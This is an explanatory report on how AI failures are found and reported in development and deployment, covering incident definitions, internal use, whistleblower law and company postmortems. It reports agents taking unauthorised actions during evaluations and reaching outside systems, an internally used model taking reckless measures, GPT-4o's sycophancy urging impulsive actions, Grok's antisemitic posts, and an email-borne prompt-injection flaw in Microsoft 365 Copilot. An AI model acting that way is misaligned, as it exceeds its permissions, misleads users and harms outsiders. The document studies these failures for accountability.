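# Reporting AI failures in development and in deployment: who reports, to whom, and in what form

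## What is a development failure, and what is a deployment failure?

A company that builds a large AI model usually runs it for its own staff before offering it to customers, and failures happen in both settings. A development failure occurs while the company is training a model, testing it or using it in-house, whether or not the damage reaches anyone outside. A deployment failure is a failure of a model or product that customers or the public can already use. Different people notice the two kinds, different laws apply to them, and companies write them up for different readers.

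A developer is the company that trains a model. EU law has a separate word, "provider", for the party that places the model on the market, which is often the same company. A deployer is any organisation that uses an AI system in its own activities, such as a hospital that sorts appointment requests with a chatbot. A developer that uses its own model to work on its own code is also a deployer, and this overlap causes much of the difficulty in telling the two kinds of failure apart.

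### From training to release

A developer first pretrains a language model by having it predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Failures at this stage mostly involve the training data. Someone may have planted corrupted text in it, or the developer may have had no right to use the data. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives the second case as an example of harm before deployment, because training on proprietary information could infringe copyright even if the model never reaches a customer.

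Reinforcement learning comes next. The developer gives the model tasks, scores its attempts automatically, and adjusts it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If the scoring code has a bug, or if a shortcut earns full marks, training strengthens the wrong habit. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, screens its training tasks for such flaws in advance. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that the screening for Claude Mythos Preview did not catch every faulty task before the model trained on it.

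During and after training, the developer evaluates the model, often in several saved versions. An evaluation can fail because the measurement is wrong. In the system card for Mythos Preview (the developer's document describing the model and its test results), Anthropic admitted to oversights, discovered late, that had put it at risk of underestimating what the model could do. An evaluation can also affect real systems outside the test. Many tests now involve agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, and an agent can act on those systems if the test machine has a live internet connection that nobody intended. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga counted roughly 30 accounts of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or evaluation, disclosed by four developers between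 July and October 2026. About half involved an agent reaching an outside party. The count comes from one vendor, and the same co-founder put the likely number at over 80.

Staff then begin to use the model for their own work, which is called internal use or internal deployment. The failures at this stage are the same as in any workplace that gives a powerful new tool wide permissions, such as deleted files, broken systems, and misuse by an employee.

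Some models then go to a few chosen customers. Mythos Preview went only to partner organisations that maintain important software, under terms that restricted it to cybersecurity. A failure at this stage can hurt customers, but there are few of them and the developer knows them all. Limited and public release can also happen together. Anthropic later released a single new model in two forms, so a fault in that model would be present in both. Claude Fable 5, with extra safeguards, was for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, was for a small number of trusted partners.

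More kinds of failure become possible after public release, because people use the product in ways that nobody tested. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) collects examples, including a $25.6 million scam carried out with the help of AI and the accidental deletion of all of a company's code.

### Words for events and words for documents

An incident is, loosely, an event in which an AI system causes harm or breaks a control. A near miss is an event that could easily have become an incident but did not. Beyond these basic definitions, people use the terms differently.

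The OECD distinguishes actual from potential harm. In Perset and Aranda's draft wording, an AI incident is an event or series of events in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. Four kinds of harm count: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of those harms, including a near miss. The wording took over 18 months of deliberation, according to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, and each country can decide how much of it to cover. Both definitions include the word "development", so a training failure can qualify as an incident or a hazard.

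Wei and Heim divide the same sequence at a different point. Suppose a model tends to delete files it classifies as rubbish. That tendency is a hazard, a condition in the system. Giving the model access to a live folder creates what they call a situation. The result is a near miss if an engineer stops the deletion in time, and a harm event if nobody does. They count both near misses and harm events as incidents, whereas the OECD would count only the completed deletion.

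A reporting rule that requires realised harm leaves out most development failures, which have often hurt nobody by the time someone notices them. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found that both public databases and statutes disagree on whether an incident requires harm. For example, the EU's "serious incident" requires it, while California's "critical safety incident" can include a model's deception of its developer before any harm follows. US federal guidance of October 2026 uses another term, "control incident", for significant actions that nobody instructed an agent to take and that breach its operator's limits or oversight (National Law Review, *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*).

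The documents that describe failures are easier to tell apart. An incident report describes one event, and the company sends it to a named recipient after discovering the event. A periodic risk report arrives at fixed intervals and assesses risk even if nothing has gone wrong. A postmortem is a published technical account of what failed, why, and what the company changed. A developer writes a system card for the release of a particular model, so it is a separate type of document, though it may also describe failures.

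Besides reporting failures, companies exchange warnings informally and have to deal with the emergency itself. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) aims to separate these three activities. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The paper defines information sharing as the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments, which depends on trust. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets set criteria. It normally goes one way, from company to government, and is usually a legal duty. Incident response means containing the event and recovering from it, and falls mainly to the developer's own technical, legal and security teams.

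The Forum would leave most near misses and early warning signs to voluntary sharing, arguing that broad mandatory triggers make serious cases harder to find and discourage candour. The worry is reasonable, but this is also the position one would expect from the firms that would have to file the reports. In practice, regulators would not learn of a large share of development failures unless companies chose to mention them.

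### Why internal use is the hard case

Internal use is neither fully development nor fully deployment, because the model is doing real work but no customer has access to it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available for use exclusively within the organisation that developed it. The paper distinguishes this from development, in which tools exist but are not yet operational, and from external deployment, in which customers or the public have access.

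Early results in training suggested that Claude Mythos Preview was unusually capable, so Anthropic, for the first time, held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. An early version became available inside the company on February 24, 2026, six weeks before Anthropic announced the model on April 7. According to the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, staff came to use it broadly in that time, often with wider permissions and less frequent human involvement than they had given earlier models. On rare occasions it took what Anthropic called reckless measures to finish a difficult task.

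Those six weeks are hard to classify as either development or deployment because an early version of the model was in use while later versions were still in training. Anthropic acknowledged that the most concerning behaviour of the early period was discovered in real internal work, not in its evaluations. The company responded by adding new training tasks to discourage that behaviour. Kwon and Casper argue that AI rules have inherited from product regulation the assumption that development ends before deployment begins, which was not true in this case.

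A six-week period of internal use is not unusual. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch in 2023. For many later models, the length of the internal period is unknown. Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that a developer may keep a model in-house for its entire life, and treats whether the Act covers such a model as an open question. Delaney and colleagues also count as "internal use" staff use of released models with enhanced capabilities, expanded access or weaker safety filters, so even a widely used product can have an internal version whose failures its customers would never see.

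Outsiders know little about how developers use AI systems internally. Kwon and Casper observe that an internal system generates none of the complaints, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors that a public product does. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix and colleagues (2025) thought it likely that internal systems could run with fewer safety constraints, but called their own account speculative because outsiders lacked insight into these systems. A year later, Kwon and Casper could be more definite about one practice, the internal use of "helpful-only" versions, which developers design to comply with any request.

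It still makes sense to class internal failures with development failures because, as in training, the developer's employees are the ones in a position to notice them. Nobody outside can start a report unless the damage spreads to someone else's systems.

### Stage, victim or cause

That reasoning sorts failures by the stage at which they happened. One could instead sort them by victim, so that a failure that harms only the developer counts as a development failure and one that harms anyone else counts as a deployment failure, or by cause, according to where someone introduced the fault. Sidhu and colleagues describe a similar division among existing schemes for classifying incidents, with one family based on why a system failed and another on the harm that resulted.

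Five invented events show how far the tests agree.

- **The leaked exam.** Engineers discover that the questions of a safety test were in the pretraining text, which makes the model's excellent score worthless. They write new questions before anyone uses the model.
- **The generous refunds.** An airline connects a publicly available model to its refund system and forgets to set a spending limit. The model pays everyone who asks.
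- **The stray test.** A contractor leaves a test machine connected to the internet. The agent under evaluation, which has no customers yet, alters the stock records of a real warehouse company.
- **The lost archive.** Staff ask an unreleased model to tidy a storage system and give it more permissions than the job needs. It deletes two months of the developer's own research records.
- **The decimal point.** A bug in the scoring code rewards unit conversions with a misplaced decimal point. Nobody notices. Five months after public release, veterinary practices find that the model has been recommending ten times the right dose.

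| Event | By stage | By victim | By cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked exam | Development | Development (nobody outside) | Development (training data) |
| Generous refunds | Deployment | Deployment (the airline) | Deployment (the airline's setup) |
| Stray test | Development | Deployment (an uninvolved company) | Development (test setup) |
| Lost archive | Development (internal use) | Development (the developer) | Deployment (permissions for live work) |
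| Decimal point | Deployment | Deployment (customers) | Development (scoring code) |

The leaked exam and the generous refunds are easy to classify. In the case of the stray test, only the victim test reflects the real damage to a company with no connection to the model. The warehouse owner is unlikely to care that the product was unreleased. The lost archive is a development failure by stage only because internal use is counted as development. Anyone who regards an operating model as deployed would call it a deployment failure, and the cause would support them, since any deployer could make the same mistake with any tool.

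The decimal-point case is the hardest of the five to classify. Even the stage test is inconclusive, because the bug dates from training and the wrong doses from five months after release. Sidhu and colleagues list when a single incident begins and ends as an unsolved question, and here a company could defensibly record one incident or two. It seems better to record two linked incidents, a development failure on the day the bug entered the scoring code and a deployment failure when the first practice received a wrong dose.

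 Separate, linked records keep both dates visible and let an investigator trace the doses back to the bug.

The tests also differ in how soon anyone can apply them. A developer usually knows on the first day whether the model was in training, in internal use or on sale. Finding everyone who suffered takes longer, and establishing the cause may take longest. The Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines that assume a finished root-cause analysis produce premature and unreliable reports. A rule that assigned first notices by cause would have the same problem.

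The cause of a failure matters most afterwards, when someone has to work out which other models have the same fault. Alongside Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had affected about 8% of the model's reinforcement learning episodes. The same error had affected the training of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and of Claude Opus 4.6, which was already available. Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons.

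## Who finds out about a failure, and who is able to report it?

Anthropic could trace that training error through three models because it holds the training records for all of them. A customer might have noticed odd answers from Claude Opus 4.6 but could not have connected them to a fault in training. In most AI failures, the evidence is similarly split among several parties, and whoever notices the damage often cannot explain it.

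### What each party can see

| Party | Can usually see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Model weights (the numbers that training adjusts), training records, test results, logs of its own service | How a customer set up the product, and what happened afterwards |
| Deployer | Its own settings and permissions, the purpose of the task, the effect on its business | Weights, training records, often the model's reasoning |
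| Evaluation contractor | The design of the test, the test machines, the agent's actions on them | Training history, results of the developer's other tests |
| Cloud or tool provider | Accounts, traffic, requests and errors | Why the model made a request |
| User | The request, the answer, the permissions they granted | Whether other people had the same problem |
| Affected outsider | The damage or the intrusion | Whether an AI system caused it, and whose |
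| Employee of the developer | Internal logs and discussions that the job gives access to | Other teams' work, and what management has told regulators |

In the example of the invented airline, a chatbot paid a refund to everyone who asked. The airline can see that it set no spending limit. Its payment company has a list of the transfers, and the passengers know only that money arrived. The developer may have the reasoning log, the text a model generates while working through a task, and if so can check whether the refund policy appears in it. An investigator needs both the airline's settings and the developer's log to decide whether the missing limit was the only problem or the model also tends to give in to customers.

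*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses a real case to show how much an outsider can learn about a failure. Security researchers found and reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email. Microsoft then fixed it. From the public advisories, Ezell and colleagues could tell that the software around the model had not blocked the attack, but not whether the model had failed to distinguish the attacker's instructions from the user's or had distinguished them and complied anyway. Those two faults need different fixes, and the public had no access to the logs that might have established which one occurred.

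### What developers and deployers should keep

Ezell and colleagues address most of their recommendations to both developers and deployers. They separate information that an incident report should include by default from more sensitive information that a company should store and give to investigators on request.

The most useful evidence is the activity log, a record of all inputs to and outputs from the model and the software around it. It includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, any web pages the agent read, and the agent's reasoning and actions. A report could include a redacted version, but the company should keep the complete log, with timestamps, anonymised user and session identifiers, and a label for the model or component involved. Readers should treat the logged reasoning with some caution, because it does not always match the process that produced the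 model's actions.

A report should also give the exact version of the model and system, a link to any public system card, and technical settings that are safe to disclose and would help someone reproduce the event. Developers should keep records of training methods and data, evaluations and safeguards. Developers and deployers should log the changes in each new version, including those to the surrounding software. After a severe incident, investigators may need supervised access to the model itself.

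The last category is information about tools such as browsers, databases and payment systems. The report should name each tool and its version and describe what it allowed the agent to do. The company should keep details of the interaction, such as what the agent attempted, whose credentials it used, what the tool returned and which errors occurred. Users have some of this information, including the permissions they gave the agent, and the paper suggests that developers ask them to volunteer it.

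All of this depends on the logs still existing. At the time of the paper, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing. In the invented case of the misplaced decimal point, veterinary practices noticed the wrong doses five months after release, so a 30-day limit would have erased the early conversations. Ezell and colleagues propose extending the storage period when an investigation becomes necessary, and storing logs for longer from the start where incidents are more likely or could be more severe. The second proposal matters more for failures that people notice late, because the early logs may be deleted before anyone knows to request an extension.

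### Two companies or one

When one company builds a model and another operates it, each has evidence about the other and a reason to use that evidence. For example, an airline that operates a model can complain that it ignores instructions, and the developer can answer that the airline never set a limit. Usually a customer or member of the public has suffered the harm and can complain separately.

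This arrangement does not guarantee an honest account, because each company can also blame the other. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes a sepsis prediction tool that made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised. A spokesperson for the developer pointed out that customers could tailor the model. A regulator can still learn from a public dispute that something went wrong and which two companies to ask.

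When a developer runs its own model internally, there may be no second company to start a dispute. The developer holds the logs and decides whether the event meets the definition of an incident. If it decides that the event does, it faces bad publicity, regulatory attention and possibly lawsuits. Ezell and colleagues observe that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings externally. A company can under-report even in good faith, because its own employees judge borderline cases and disclosure would hurt their employer.

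### How often companies respond

Richards and colleagues examined what companies do after an incident becomes public. They used the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news stories. When they downloaded it in March 2025, it contained 962 incidents and 4,743 reports about them. They sorted the incidents by who was harmed, whether the database named a developer and a deployer, and whether these were the same organisation.

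Since 2023 the database's editors have tagged reports that contain a response, meaning an official public statement from an organisation allegedly responsible. The tag appeared on 163 reports, covering 48 incidents. Richards and colleagues read the material on all 48 and found only five tagged reports that met the definition. One was a Microsoft blog post about Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages within a day of its launch. Another was a report by the operator of a security robot that collided with a toddler. The other tagged reports contained comments that journalists or regulators obtained from companies, or reactions from people who were not responsible, such as victims, parents and legislators. The five responses that met the definition lacked the technical detail that other developers would need to avoid the same failure.

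The developer was also the deployer in almost 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. This is weak evidence that a company in both roles finds it easier to stay silent, because the gap is about six cases out of 48 and most of the tags did not mark company responses. Many of the companies in both roles ran consumer products such as social media feeds and driver-assistance systems, where the harm was visible, so the comparison is a poor guide to internal use. Developers did not always respond when another company was the deployer, either. Richards and colleagues found no response from the large technology companies whose language models other businesses had deployed.

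A company's response may also depend on who was harmed. Microsoft published a blog post after Tay offended users, but it opened an official investigation within a month when a different Microsoft incident harmed an organisation. Richards and colleagues call the evidence for this pattern tentative.

It is often unclear whom to ask. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies entries from the same database, lists the developer as unknown in almost half of reported incidents. This is hard to reconcile with Richards and colleagues, who found both the developer and the deployer named in 71.5% of incidents. The two projects may have used different versions of the database or different counting rules. A rise in deepfake scams could also explain part of the gap, since scammers rarely disclose which tool they used.

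### Discovery from outside

Outsiders may discover a failure that a company doesn't disclose. A victim may trace an intrusion, a security researcher may find a flaw, or a journalist may collect complaints. California lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to its Office of Emergency Services. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

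Outsiders are poorly placed to discover failures that happen during development. The MIT AI Risk Repository classes only 2% of recorded incidents as pre-deployment. A language model assigns these classifications, and the project's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes checking them against human reviewers on just ten incidents, so the exact percentage deserves little weight. The figure may also predate many of the disclosures of 2026. It cannot show that development failures are rare, because the database depends on what becomes public. TIME notes that journalists cover only some real-world incidents and that not all of those reach the database. Before journalists can cover a failure that stayed inside a company, someone must tell them about it.

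### Employees who speak up

When a failure has no outside victim, the person able to report it will usually be an employee. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who in 2024 risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them, and that ordinary whistleblower law did not help because it protects reports of illegal conduct, while the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

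The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, partly closes that gap. It applies to frontier developers, which are those that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strongest protections are for a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The developer may not silence or punish such an employee for disclosing either of two things, provided the employee has reasonable cause to believe it:

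- The developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.
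- The developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules, for example by failing to report a critical safety incident.

The employee may report to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with power to investigate. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and share the disclosures every quarter with officers and directors other than those accused in them. If the employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

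Other employees rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations, including violations of SB 53. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that because staff can report a company for failing to file an incident report, the company has a reason to tell them when it has filed one.

SB 53's protections for whistleblowers have large gaps. In the invented case of the lost archive, where a model deleted two months of its developer's research records, an employee who told the Attorney General would probably not be protected, because nobody was in danger and the developer had broken none of the law's rules. LawAI also finds it unclear who counts as a covered employee, and notes that the law does not explicitly protect disclosure to the public even when danger is imminent. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial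 for a large developer. A lawsuit could cost more. LawAI expects a successful whistleblower to receive damages, but Tech Policy Press criticises the law for lacking compensatory and punitive damages.

It also matters who receives a report. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers whom it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. OpenAI said that they had mishandled sensitive information and violated its policies, but it did not say what the information was, so outsiders cannot judge whether the public needed it. SB 53 does not list outside safety organisations as recipients. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that the dismissals show the danger of self-policing. Koch helps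 AI whistleblowers and is not a neutral source, but the dismissals could discourage other employees from reporting even if OpenAI's account is correct.

Some employees resign instead. In the same week, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left and said publicly that AI companies were not nearly careful enough. thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes his statement, which calls for a change of culture. Such a warning can prompt an investigation, but it cannot replace a dated account of a particular failure.

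### When a contractor runs the test

Developers often hire outside firms to test their models, so the first person to see a failure may not work for the developer. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent system developers* page lists one such case, in which Claude Opus 4.7 reportedly reached a real company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation that Anthropic conducted with the firm Irregular.

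SB 53 places the duty to report on the frontier developer. A testing firm that has trained no frontier model has no such duty, and giving it access to a model for evaluation does not count as deployment. Its staff are also poorly protected. Early drafts of the bill protected contractors, the San Francisco Public Press reported, but late amendments removed them, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. LawAI says that evaluation providers have no protection from retaliation, even if they take part in a government investigation. A developer could therefore stop hiring a firm that reported it.

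The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover independent contractors and former employees, but it was still pending in November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

When a contractor runs the test, the developer still seems the right party to file the formal report, because it has the model and its training history and can check whether the same behaviour occurred in other tests. The contractor has the test machines and may know about the failure days earlier, so it should preserve its logs and notify the developer immediately. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident but does not specify whether a contractor's knowledge counts as the developer's. A contract could settle this by counting the 15 days from when the contractor first learns of the event.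 It should also name the party that will warn any outside company the test has affected, and allow the contractor to report to the authorities itself if the developer misses the deadline.

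## How are failures in released products reported?

Customers can see a released product fail, so its developer has less control over when the failure becomes public. The company usually reports the fault on its status page, in notices to customers and sometimes in a postmortem. Some companies also publish periodic reports on people who misuse their models. Anyone outside the company can submit a case to a public incident database or complain to a regulator.

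### Status pages and customer notices

A status page is a public web page where a company records interruptions to its service. On July 25, 2026, a faulty configuration update disrupted ChatGPT and other OpenAI products for about 50 minutes, and for another half hour later that night. Engineers had removed the update after the first disruption, but a bug in the deployment system let an automated process install it again. OpenAI (2026) reported the times to the minute, followed by the impact, the root cause, the resolution and its plans to prevent a recurrence.

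This format suits outages because software can count failed requests. A chatbot that gives worse answers still answers on time, so automatic monitoring may not detect the problem. Customers are often the first to notice, and the company then has to decide whether their complaints reflect a fault or ordinary variation.

Companies also tell customers about planned changes, in release notes or in a running list called a changelog. A customer who notices odd behaviour on Friday can connect it with Thursday's model update, but only if the notes are detailed enough.

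### OpenAI and the flattering model

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff watched early usage and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday, April 27, they could see that the model was misbehaving. They changed its standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

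OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29, five days after the release began. It attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback and gave little detail. The longer postmortem followed on May 2. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) called the first post "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good postmortem of an outage.

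OpenAI scores a model's responses with several reward signals during reinforcement learning. This update added one based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal, combined with other changes that had each looked beneficial, weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

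OpenAI also had a warning before release, when some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The company launched the update and later called this the wrong decision. As in the invented case of the misplaced decimal point, the failure began in training and appeared after release.

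OpenAI promised that behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a launch even when the measurements look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference.

The postmortem covers the cause much more fully than the effects. OpenAI named mental health and emotional over-reliance as concerns but did not estimate how many people the update had harmed. Later that year, the New York Times published an article about people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling". The article prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy, which discusses the April update.

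### Anthropic and the three infrastructure bugs

The faults that degraded Claude in August and September 2025 had nothing to do with training. They were in the infrastructure, the machines and software that run a finished model for customers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs:

- From August 5, the system sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. On August 29 a routine change in how the company spread traffic among servers made it worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the figure was 16%.
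- From August 25, a configuration error occasionally made models produce Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer, or obvious mistakes in computer code.
- A change to how Claude selects each word exposed a bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for the chips. The most probable next word sometimes dropped out of consideration.

In December 2024, engineers installed a workaround for a problem related to the compiler bug. They removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause, but the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault.

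Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The symptoms varied by platform and user. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server, and some had many because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server.

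Anthropic described the August 5 bug on its status page on September 9, 35 days after the bug began. It had already acknowledged part of the trouble. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes an earlier notice about a problem that lasted 56.5 hours in late August. The September 9 entry in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) listed two bugs as resolved. Three days later the company added another model to those affected by the second bug, and its September 17 postmortem described both bugs together with a third. Early notices help customers, but researchers who count incidents should wait for the corrected version.

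Anthropic promised evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run them continuously on the systems customers use. It also promised tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy.

### xAI and Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, it posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler that anyone on X could see. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes much of the company's later account. An update had gone live at about 11 p.m. on July 7 and stayed live for 16 hours, until xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot. The company said its own staff noticed the replies on the morning of July 8.

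On July 9 Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which placed much of the blame on people who had manipulated it. Late on July 11, four days after the update, xAI apologised and blamed its own code. It said the update had accidentally restored old instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct" and another to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, which led it to repeat other users' extremism. Engadget notes that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting, which is hard to explain by compliance alone.

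xAI identified the responsible instructions by experimenting with different parts of the text. It said that it had deleted the old code and reorganised the system, and that it would publish Grok's new standing instructions. Its statement named the exact sentences at fault, which is unusually specific, but did not explain why testing had failed to stop the update.

### A repeat in 2026

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code complained for weeks that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes. On March 4 the company reduced the default amount of reasoning the model does before answering, because long pauses made the program look frozen. On March 26 it released a change that was meant to clear old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it on every later turn, so the model no longer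 had access to its reasons for earlier choices. On April 16 the company instructed the model to write less, which hurt the quality of its code.

Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three by April 20 and published its explanation on April 23. Once again, neither its evaluations nor its employees' use had reproduced the problems at first. An unrelated change to the display hid the reasoning bug in most sessions. The company promised that more employees would use the same version as customers, that it would test every change to Claude Code's standing instructions on each model, and that it would introduce risky changes gradually. In 2025 it had also promised better evaluations, but mainly to catch faults in its servers, whereas the 2026 faults were in the software around the model.

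The size of the decline remained uncertain. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, the instruction to write less lowered scores by 3%. In *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, Nolan (2026) reports that the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in code quality. The figures measure different things, and neither came from an independent investigator with access to Anthropic's records.

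Nolan also reports that Anthropic's earlier messages had implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been transparent and pointed to its postmortem. Executives had earlier attributed the complaints to changes listed in the company's public changelog. But a changelog entry describes a change the company meant to make, so users cannot learn from it about a bug the company has not found.

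| Product | Fault began | First explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | April 24, 2025 | April 29 (5 days) | May 2 (8 days) |
| Grok | July 7, 2025 | July 9 (2 days) | July 11 (4 days) |
| Claude, August 5 bug | August 5, 2025 | September 9 (35 days) | September 17 (43 days) |
| Claude Code, first change | March 4, 2026 | Partial replies before April 23 | April 23 (50 days) |

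These delays are a poor measure of candour because some failures are easier to notice than others. Grok's replies were public and clearly abnormal, while a bug in 0.8% of requests looks like bad luck to most of the people it affects. The sample is also biased towards companies that published something.

### Reports on misuse

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish periodic reports on people who have used their models for fraud, hacking or propaganda. In these cases the product may have worked as the user wanted, and the failure, if there was one, was in the safeguards. The reports mostly describe accounts that the company detected and closed. Other companies can learn about new kinds of scams from them, but the reports cannot show how much misuse went undetected. Closing accounts also doesn't stop criminals who run freely downloadable models on their own computers, because they don't need an account.

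### Public databases

Public databases collect cases whether or not the company that released the product cooperates. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors group reports about the same event into one incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) explains that researchers can download the whole collection and add their own classifications. Of the two main classification schemes, one covers the harm and the other covers the system's goals, its methods and how it failed.

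Like the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor draws on the news, but it uses software to find and sort the articles. The press is more likely to cover a deepfake scam with a named victim than a bug that an engineer catches during training. In 2026, the public learned of failures during testing and internal use largely because companies disclosed them or outsiders suffered an intrusion. Incident totals also rise and fall with press interest, so they are a weak guide to whether AI is becoming more dangerous.

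AI incident reporting has little secure support. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found only two organisations actively collecting AI incidents from the public. CSET's summary of the report adds that the incident databases depend on volunteers and irregular donations.

McGregor, who founded the database, had hoped that companies and governments would contribute their own records. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he concludes that this has not happened as he had hoped, and blames liability. A plaintiff has to establish harm, and a company that keeps a careful record of harms may have to hand it over in a lawsuit. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending.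 Companies do collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as bug reports and user complaints. The Claude postmortems fit this description because they measure the problem in requests and test scores and do not count losses to customers.

McGregor advises companies to record incidents internally and have their lawyers turn the lessons into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This could make a company's own products safer, but other developers and the public would learn nothing from it. He advises governments to start by collecting security incidents, for which procedures already exist and political resistance is lower, but this would leave out failures such as GPT-4o's flattery.

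### Complaints to regulators

A person harmed by an AI product can sometimes complain to the regulator for that industry. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration accepts reports about medical devices and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration handles vehicle defects, whether or not the product contains AI. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, recommend using these reporting systems for AI failures where possible, so that companies do not have to report the same event twice.

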